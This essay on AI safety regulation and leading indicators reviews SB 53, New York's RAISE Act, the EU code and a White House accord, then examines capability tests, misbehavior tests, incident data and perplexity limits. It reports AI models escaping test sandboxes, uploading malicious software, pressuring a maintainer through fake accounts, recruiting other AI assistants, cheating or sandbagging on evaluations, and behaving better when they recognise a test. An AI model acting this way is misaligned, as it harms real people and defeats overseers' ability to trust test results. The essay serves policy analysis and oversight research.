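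### Where the evidence is better

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could examine each one in depth. By comparison, CIRCIA, the pending US rule on reporting cyber incidents, would cover about 316,000 organizations. Frontier developers are also fairly alike, which in Coglianese and Lazer's framework would favor prescriptive rules if the technology were stable. Because it is still changing, AI developers fall in the same part of the table as banks for harms that are hard to measure.

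There are too few AI developers for some statistical comparisons. If there were ten developers and five adopted a safeguard, it would take 460 years to collect 2,300 firm-years of data in each group.

AI safety studies can compare test runs instead of developers, because a model can be copied and tested repeatedly. If a safeguard reduces some misbehavior from 2 percent of test runs to 1 percent, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 runs with the safeguard and 2,300 without it, by the same formula. A developer can complete these in hours. If a model never misbehaves in 100,000 independent runs, the rule of three puts its rate of misbehavior below 3 in 100,000, while a bank would need 100,000 years without an incident to establish the same bound on its annual rate.

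This is a big advantage, but the result holds only for situations that resemble the test. It also bounds only the failure rate per run, not the total harm. If that bound is 3 in 100,000, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 failures a day. And because every copy of a model has the same flaws, a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat the others, much as one flood could disable all three safety systems at a nuclear plant.

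Developers can also learn a lot from ordinary use. When people use a model over the internet, their requests pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can search its logs after a crime or count how often people ask for help with one. It could also switch on a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves. This would separate the safeguard's effect from the effects of everything else careful firms do, which was not possible with Marsh's insurance data. Developers should not run such experiments on safeguards against mass murder. But a developer that lets people download its model usually can't see what they do with it, and a regulator sees only the logs that a developer hands over.

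For less extreme harms, outsiders are already collecting evidence. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits and says its protections for young users lead the industry.

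These are allegations, and the number of suits is a poor measure of how common the harm is. But a lawsuit responds to an outcome and does not require a legislature to decide in advance how many harmful conversations are acceptable. It can also force a company to turn over its records, though the threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from writing things down, as it does in breach investigations.

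Another source is public databases, the best known of which is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that relies mostly on news reports. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported 123 incidents for 2023 from this database. The next edition reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56 percent, which implies that the 2023 total had by then grown to about 149. The totals as first published would give a rise of 89 percent. Even the 56 percent rise may partly reflect more use of AI and more journalists writing about it.

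Official incident counts should be available starting in 2027, when California's SB 53 begins requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual anonymized summary of the incident reports it has reviewed.

### What the rules ask for

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US law of its kind. Its main duties apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

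The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page pledge that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. It has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

| Duty | Where it appears | Process or result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework, including the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities | SB 53, RAISE, EU code | Process |
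| Assess the risk of catastrophe and disclose the findings | SB 53, RAISE, EU code | Process |
| Bring in outside evaluators or auditors | EU code (with exceptions), accord | Process |
| Set up a safety team and a board committee to oversee it | Accord | Process |
| Adopt minimum standards for internal controls | Accord | Process |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53, RAISE, EU code | A result triggers the duty, but the rules set no limit on results |

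The capability thresholds come closest to a performance-based rule. A framework might commit a developer to stronger protections once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, a capability that can be tested. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own frameworks. US meat plants similarly must stay within hazard limits they set themselves. SB 53 requires more of AI developers than the federal guidelines require of banks, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague, because a vague threshold is hard to violate.

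In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a prominent accusation against OpenAI under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish a document, though the law did not require it to report the hacking of another company. The missing assessments may well matter, because they cover the kind of danger the hack exposed. California has also responded to the hack, and its attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' behavior (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026).

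The hack fell outside SB 53 because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the main types: tampering with a model that causes serious harm, an actual catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The last type seems to describe the Hugging Face case, but it counts only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Britain's reporting rules for essential services have a similar gap.

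Incidents that do qualify will yield little data. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it and whether the event involved internal use of a model, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. New York's form covers the same four things, according to IRMI. Neither includes the number of people harmed, the cost or the safeguards in place, so the reports could repeat the problem Scott found in company filings on cyber incidents, few of which gave a cost. Californians won't be able to request the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The EU code is better because it covers the resulting harm, the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related data on near misses.

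The deadlines vary more than the forms. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. New York allows 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* singles this out as a marked departure from California's law.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will write the detailed rules under the RAISE Act, already has a cybersecurity regulation for financial firms with the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. That regulation, in force since 2017, also requires each firm to maintain a written security program, appoint a chief information security officer and certify its compliance every year. The department's officials have enforced it for almost a decade and will probably borrow from it, regardless of how much data on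 AI they have.

The White House accord is the purest process rule of the four. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, companies should have internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee it all. In December 2026 the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are due to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

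On this timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. It also appears to set those standards itself, so it could choose ones it already meets. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors. Her question is still a good one, given the favorable report Twitter's assessor wrote.

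The hack illustrates the risk of checklist compliance. OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate the model from the web, but the model bypassed it. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI isolated its models during testing could have marked that requirement as met. The accord asks auditors to verify that controls work as expected, which a good auditor would do by trying to break out of the sandbox, but a superficial audit could also satisfy the December deadline.

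### The dispute over acting before the evidence arrives

People who agree that the data are poor still disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way to resolve this dilemma because the law is supposed to generate evidence for later rules. Several of the report's writers also worked on the state-commissioned study that first outlined this approach, so they are partly assessing their own idea.

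*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should rest on evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as observed harm. On this view, a legislature can act before a catastrophe, but it needs more than a plausible account of how harm could occur.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry about requiring too much evidence before regulating AI. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. A high standard of proof also leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study, and the AI companies that would be regulated hold much of the relevant information. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to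 produce evidence, and they propose 15 goals for doing so.

The alarms about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be justified, so these cases can't show how often early alarms are false. The tobacco companies were also disputing evidence about people who had already died, and nobody has comparable evidence about losing control of AI. The case for the proposal is still fairly strong, because a rule that makes developers disclose what they know puts little burden on them if the alarm is false, and it is most useful when nobody can tell whether it is.

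The dispute is then over which process rules to write. Coglianese and Colton Crum favor management-based rules in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), arguing that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to set the right guardrails in advance. A management-based rule is the leash in the title, since it gives firms room to explore under supervision. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

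Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, agree that governments should begin with broad principles, but argue that the rules should become more specific as safety practices mature. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, and nobody yet knows which ones would work. The paper therefore recommends that governments also supervise developers closely and quickly hire the people they need to do it.

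Cybersecurity provides a rough test of that plan. The FTC's Safeguards Rule of 2002 began with broad requirements for a security program, and in 2021 the agency added specific controls such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. The transition can happen, but it took 19 years, and the federal bank guidelines have changed much less since 2001. Change that slow would be nearly useless for AI. Schuett and colleagues could fairly reply that bank regulators never had the close supervision and rapid hiring they recommend, but neither SB 53 nor the accord guarantees these for AI.

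I expect broad rules to become more specific only if someone learns which safeguards work, so the evidence SB 53 is meant to generate matters most here. The law requires developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments, which researchers can compare. Every three months, developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains.

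But the law led to no report on the most informative incident of its first year, and its incident form has no question about which safeguards failed. A legislature could fix both faults without settling how dangerous AI is. It would only have to extend the law to serious near misses and add a few questions to the form.

### Missing data, firms' preferences or both

The case that missing evidence shaped the rules is stronger for these laws than for cybersecurity. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill tougher than SB 53 and by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then turned to a group of experts, whose work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 followed the report's advice on transparency. Nobody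 consulted the breach record in this way before writing the bank guidelines.

However, lack of data doesn't explain every provision dropped between the early proposals and the final laws. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violations caused deaths or serious damage, and it would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53 has no audit requirement, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability were traded away. New York's final law also lacks the third-party audits in earlier drafts and sets lower fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

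Neither liability nor auditing requires a reliable count of past harm. A court can order a company to pay for the first disaster of its kind, and an auditor can test a sandbox that no model has escaped. Governor Kathy Hochul gave a different reason for New York's changes, writing that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A lack of specificity might justify rewriting an audit requirement, but it is a weak reason to drop one.

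An audit is itself a process control, so its removal suggests that developers favor rules that cost little and leave outsiders little power to check their work, rather than process rules in general. The accord complicates this interpretation, because six companies have now agreed to outside audits. But they agreed voluntarily, after a string of embarrassing incidents, and face no penalty for a bad result.

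These AI safety rules probably demand plans and disclosures mainly because there is no record of catastrophes. Even with perfect data, the need to act before a disaster would justify some process rules. Firms' preferences better explain why the mandatory US rules leave so much of the checking to developers. The missing-data explanation is much weaker for lesser harms, such as hacks and dangerous advice, because evidence of them already exists.

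Those preferences can change. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal defines these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would probably cover the Hugging Face hack, but not a model that escaped its sandbox and did nothing else. The proposal would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company may have commercial as well as safety reasons for making it.

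In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). As with ChoicePoint and the state breach laws, a few alarming incidents led the government to act before anyone had published an official count of such incidents.

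## What could serve as leading indicators for AI safety

Governments that want to act before the next alarming incident need something to measure beforehand. Unlike with a refinery, researchers can rerun a copy of an AI model from the moment before it went wrong, change one fact, and see whether it does the same thing again. These tests are less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would.

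### Tests of dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks that would cause harm if done maliciously and counts how many it completes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, as well as longer simulated attacks. The scores are supposed to predict how much damage someone could do with the model. Developers can base the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks on these scores.

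Scores on hacking tests seem to reflect a real skill. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems while attempting capture-the-flag exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public repository of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. No comparable evidence confirms the results of tests of knowledge about biological weapons, and there is no safe way to get it.

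A low score on a capability test is harder to trust than a high one. Standard tests cap how much computing a model can use, and UK AISI found that raising the caps changed both how capable models appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. Suppose a threshold is a 50 percent success rate on an attack, and a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts. The model is far below the threshold, but a criminal who can afford 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A threshold therefore needs to specify the attacker's budget as well as a score.

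A model could also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores can mislead too, because a model that cheats may not have the skill being tested. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

Capability tests are most useful for estimating how much time is left to prepare. In 2026 UK AISI found that two leading models with downloadable weights were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. When a closed model passes a hacking threshold, banks and hospitals can expect criminals to have an equivalent model within months, and its developer won't be able to enforce any safeguards on it.

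### Tests of misbehavior

A capable model does no harm by itself if it stays within its instructions. UK AISI says it is "a significantly harder scientific problem" to test whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity than to test what they can do.

A near miss in July 2026 let UK AISI study this problem closely. The institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access on and some safety filters off. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment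 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. If this was an honest mistake, evidence that they were real should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access responded to its actions.

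They also asked the model directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section that explicitly prohibited attacking, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A test that only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would therefore have given it a good score in the same situations where it attacked. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked after stating that the attack would harm real people, though for some the result depended on how the question was worded.

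To see how common the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it stopped short:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
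| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but GPT-5.5's result is much less reassuring because it stopped mainly due to practical barriers, which a more capable model might overcome. Its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had attack rates of 7 and 32 percent. The reasons a model stops may therefore give earlier warning than its attack rate.

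Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their behavior. To see how much this matters, suppose a model never attacks when it recognizes the test and attacks in 60 percent of the other runs, the same rate as Mythos 5. To score 1 percent overall, it would have to recognize the test more than 98 percent of the time. If it instead recognized the test 80 percent of the time, a score of 1 percent would mean that it attacked in 5 percent of the remaining runs, which would still be a big improvement.

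Nobody can reliably measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

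The scores also vary greatly between tests. In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. In UK AISI's exercises, those two newer models attacked in 1 percent of runs or fewer. Mythos 5 did worst in both, so a regulator could put some trust in the ranking, but not in a rule such as "no more than 5 percent".

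A clean result covers only the kind of misbehavior the test looks for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. That result was useful, but it could not have predicted an attack on a software maintainer. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

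### Misbehavior in real use

The past rate of failures in ordinary use is supposed to predict the future rate, and the samples can be very large. Counting failures in ordinary use also avoids most of the problems with artificial tests, although some models write that they are in a simulation even when they are not.

By the rule of three, a million interactions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3 per million, or 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion interactions a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three billion interactions without a failure, which the service would have in three days. So for a popular model, the difficulty is noticing failures rather than collecting enough data. If the developer's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, a million interactions with no detected failures are consistent with a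 rate as high as 30 per million, or 30,000 failures a day.

The worst failures may also be the hardest to detect. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because they also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated.

The calculation also holds only if future use resembles past use. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and a second scan of those found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

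Both figures can be right, because very few of the 481 million transcripts involved a long hacking exercise with internet access. An average over all use would hide a dangerous failure rate in a rare kind of task, and would rise sharply if that kind of task became popular. Developers could reduce this problem by reporting separate rates for long unsupervised tasks, security work and ordinary conversation.

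### Near misses shared between developers

A near-miss report from one developer is useful to others if their models are likely to fail in the same way, and there is good evidence that they are. After Anthropic's model attacked a software maintainer, UK AISI's exercises found the same behavior in two of OpenAI's models. Anthropic has also built tests based on other companies' incidents, including one inspired by the hack of Hugging Face.

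Early reports can be badly wrong, though. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that the models had acted recklessly. Another developer that read only the July report might have checked its network settings but not changed its training.

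The July count was also too low. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. That incident had happened in January, so for about seven months no other developer could have learned from it.

Reports can also make one problem look like several. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than four unrelated incidents would be. The common partner is also a good reason to share reports, since any other developer that used its exercises would want to check those exercises.

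Developers have reasons to keep quiet. The Record noted that the summer's disclosures raised questions about liability and what companies should have to disclose. The transcripts may also contain working attack methods or information about victims. UK AISI and Anthropic handled this material by letting a few researchers at each organization read the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted versions. Developers could use the same arrangement among themselves, and a regulator could promise lighter penalties for prompt reports, as the FAA does for pilots.

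### Risk models with indicators attached

These measurements don't establish how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, starts with that decision and borrows from nuclear power and aviation. In this framework, a regulator, or the developer if there is no regulator, first sets a *risk tolerance*, such as a 10 percent limit on the yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Aviation's tolerance is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

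The developer then models, step by step, how the harm could happen and chooses two kinds of indicator. A *key risk indicator* measures the danger, for example by the model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures the safeguards, for example by the share of dangerous requests they block. Each risk threshold has a matching control threshold, so if the hacking score passes a set level, the safeguards must block at least a set share of dangerous requests.

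In the simplest case, the risk falls in proportion to the share of dangerous attempts that the safeguards stop. If *U* is the yearly chance of disaster without safeguards and *T* is the tolerated chance, the share they must stop is at least

1 − *T*/*U*

With a tolerance of 1 percent a year, the requirement rises quickly as the model becomes more dangerous:

| Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts safeguards must stop |
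|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 98% |

*U* is very hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. This has the same weakness as annual loss expectancy, because the experts have no record of such attacks to learn from. If they estimate *U* at 5 percent and it is actually 20 percent, safeguards that stop 80 percent of attempts would leave a risk of 4 percent a year, four times the tolerance.

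The method's advantage is that outsiders can see each assumption and test some of them. Few developers had adopted it by 2025, and Campos and colleagues found none that had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework zero percent for quantitative risk thresholds because it had none. In the same framework, the developer promised to restrict some systems to "authorized users" without defining who they were.

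Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks. If nobody can raise the share of attempts that safeguards stop, developers can stay within the tolerance only by limiting how capable the model becomes.

### One number for capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to set such limits (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet an agreed milestone. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called on all labs to agree on limits and require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter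 than people AI can get*).

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8. This means its uncertainty is, on average, about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

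As models have improved, many tests have become too easy to show differences between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes loss as remarkably durable by comparison, and notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the stage when it learns to predict text. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's.

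But the loss figures leave out *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards models for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports scores of 127 and 149 for them on a general capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A regulator watching only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

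Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as frontier capability (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for closed models, a year's progress would take almost two years under a limit, with a range of 16 months to nearly three years. Ivanov is unsure that it does hold. The slowdown could also be smaller, because developers that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into the other stages.

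Kaplan objects that a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on fairly indirect evidence, that training that favors completing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behavior. The limit might therefore encourage the kind of training most likely to produce reckless models.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. It would pass any limit and could still be extremely capable. An inspector would easily notice that trick, but might miss training data that raised perplexity more subtly.

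Even honest developers can get different perplexities for equally good models. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 50 on the same passage. One splits the passage into 25 tokens, so its loss is 2 per token and its perplexity is 7.4. The other splits it into 20 longer tokens, so its loss is 2.5 per token and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem. The developers would also have to use the same passage, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily provide.

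Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what developers would do while waiting at the limit. A company could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. Someone could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because a delay is useful and developers could add further limits later. Perplexity seems better suited to triggering closer inspection than to serving as the only limit, since it doesn't measure whether a model misbehaves.

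### When an indicator becomes a target

Any of these indicators may stop predicting harm once developers have a reason to improve it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) provides direct evidence from Anthropic experiments on older Claude models. The experiments used a test that measured how often models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about how Claude should behave, and why, also helped.

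A regulator could not have told from the test scores alone whether a developer had improved the model's behavior generally or only on the kind of case tested. Even an honest developer might produce the narrower improvement, since training a model on the cases it fails is an obvious way to try to fix it.

Scores can be misleading even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5 percent of runs, and tests each version 100 times. There is about a 53 percent chance that at least one version misbehaves no more than once. If the developer releases the version with the best score, the developer may report a rate of 1 percent or less for a model that is no safer than the others. Retesting that version on new cases would usually reveal the error.

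Some safety tests mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose with capability, so a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Scores on newer tests of misbehavior do not necessarily rise with capability, since Mythos 5 did worse than the less capable Opus 4.8 in UK AISI's exercises. But a more capable model may be better at recognizing a test, which would again make safety scores rise with capability.

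### Making indicators harder to game

Unseen tests are the most direct protection, and the separate audits in the Kutasov experiments show their value, but they have to be replaced regularly. Anthropic has added exercises based on its incidents to its pre-release testing, and these will help catch known problems. But the more often its engineers see the scores and adjust the model in response, the less the scores will reveal about unknown problems. Outside bodies could keep a stock of private tests, use each a few times and then publish it.

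Outside testers also have less reason to choose flattering tests, but they need good access. UK AISI could study the July incident properly only because it could read the models' full written reasoning. But it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so it could only guess at the causes. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

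Using several measures helps most when they have different weaknesses. Tests that all rely on a model's written reasoning could fail together if that reasoning is misleading. The monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, but Anthropic found that a filter designed to block cyberattacks would have stopped it. UK AISI's security team noticed the institute's own incident from data leaving the network, which did not depend on anything the model wrote. A regulator could also require developers to report how often a model misbehaves alongside how often it recognizes the test, so that a drop in misbehavior would not be mistaken for an improvement when test recognition had risen.

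The best check of a leading indicator is whether it predicts later incidents. Mythos 5's poor scores do not count as a successful prediction, because researchers designed those tests after its incidents and partly to reproduce them. In a fairer check, developers would publish each model's scores before release and compare them with its serious incidents over the following year, adjusting for how much people used the model and for what.

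That check would not need thousands of incidents. Suppose two models are used equally, and the next five serious incidents all involve the one with the worse score. If the models were equally dangerous, this would happen one time in 32. But the incidents would have to be independent, unlike several that came from one partner's exercises, and developers would have to report them.
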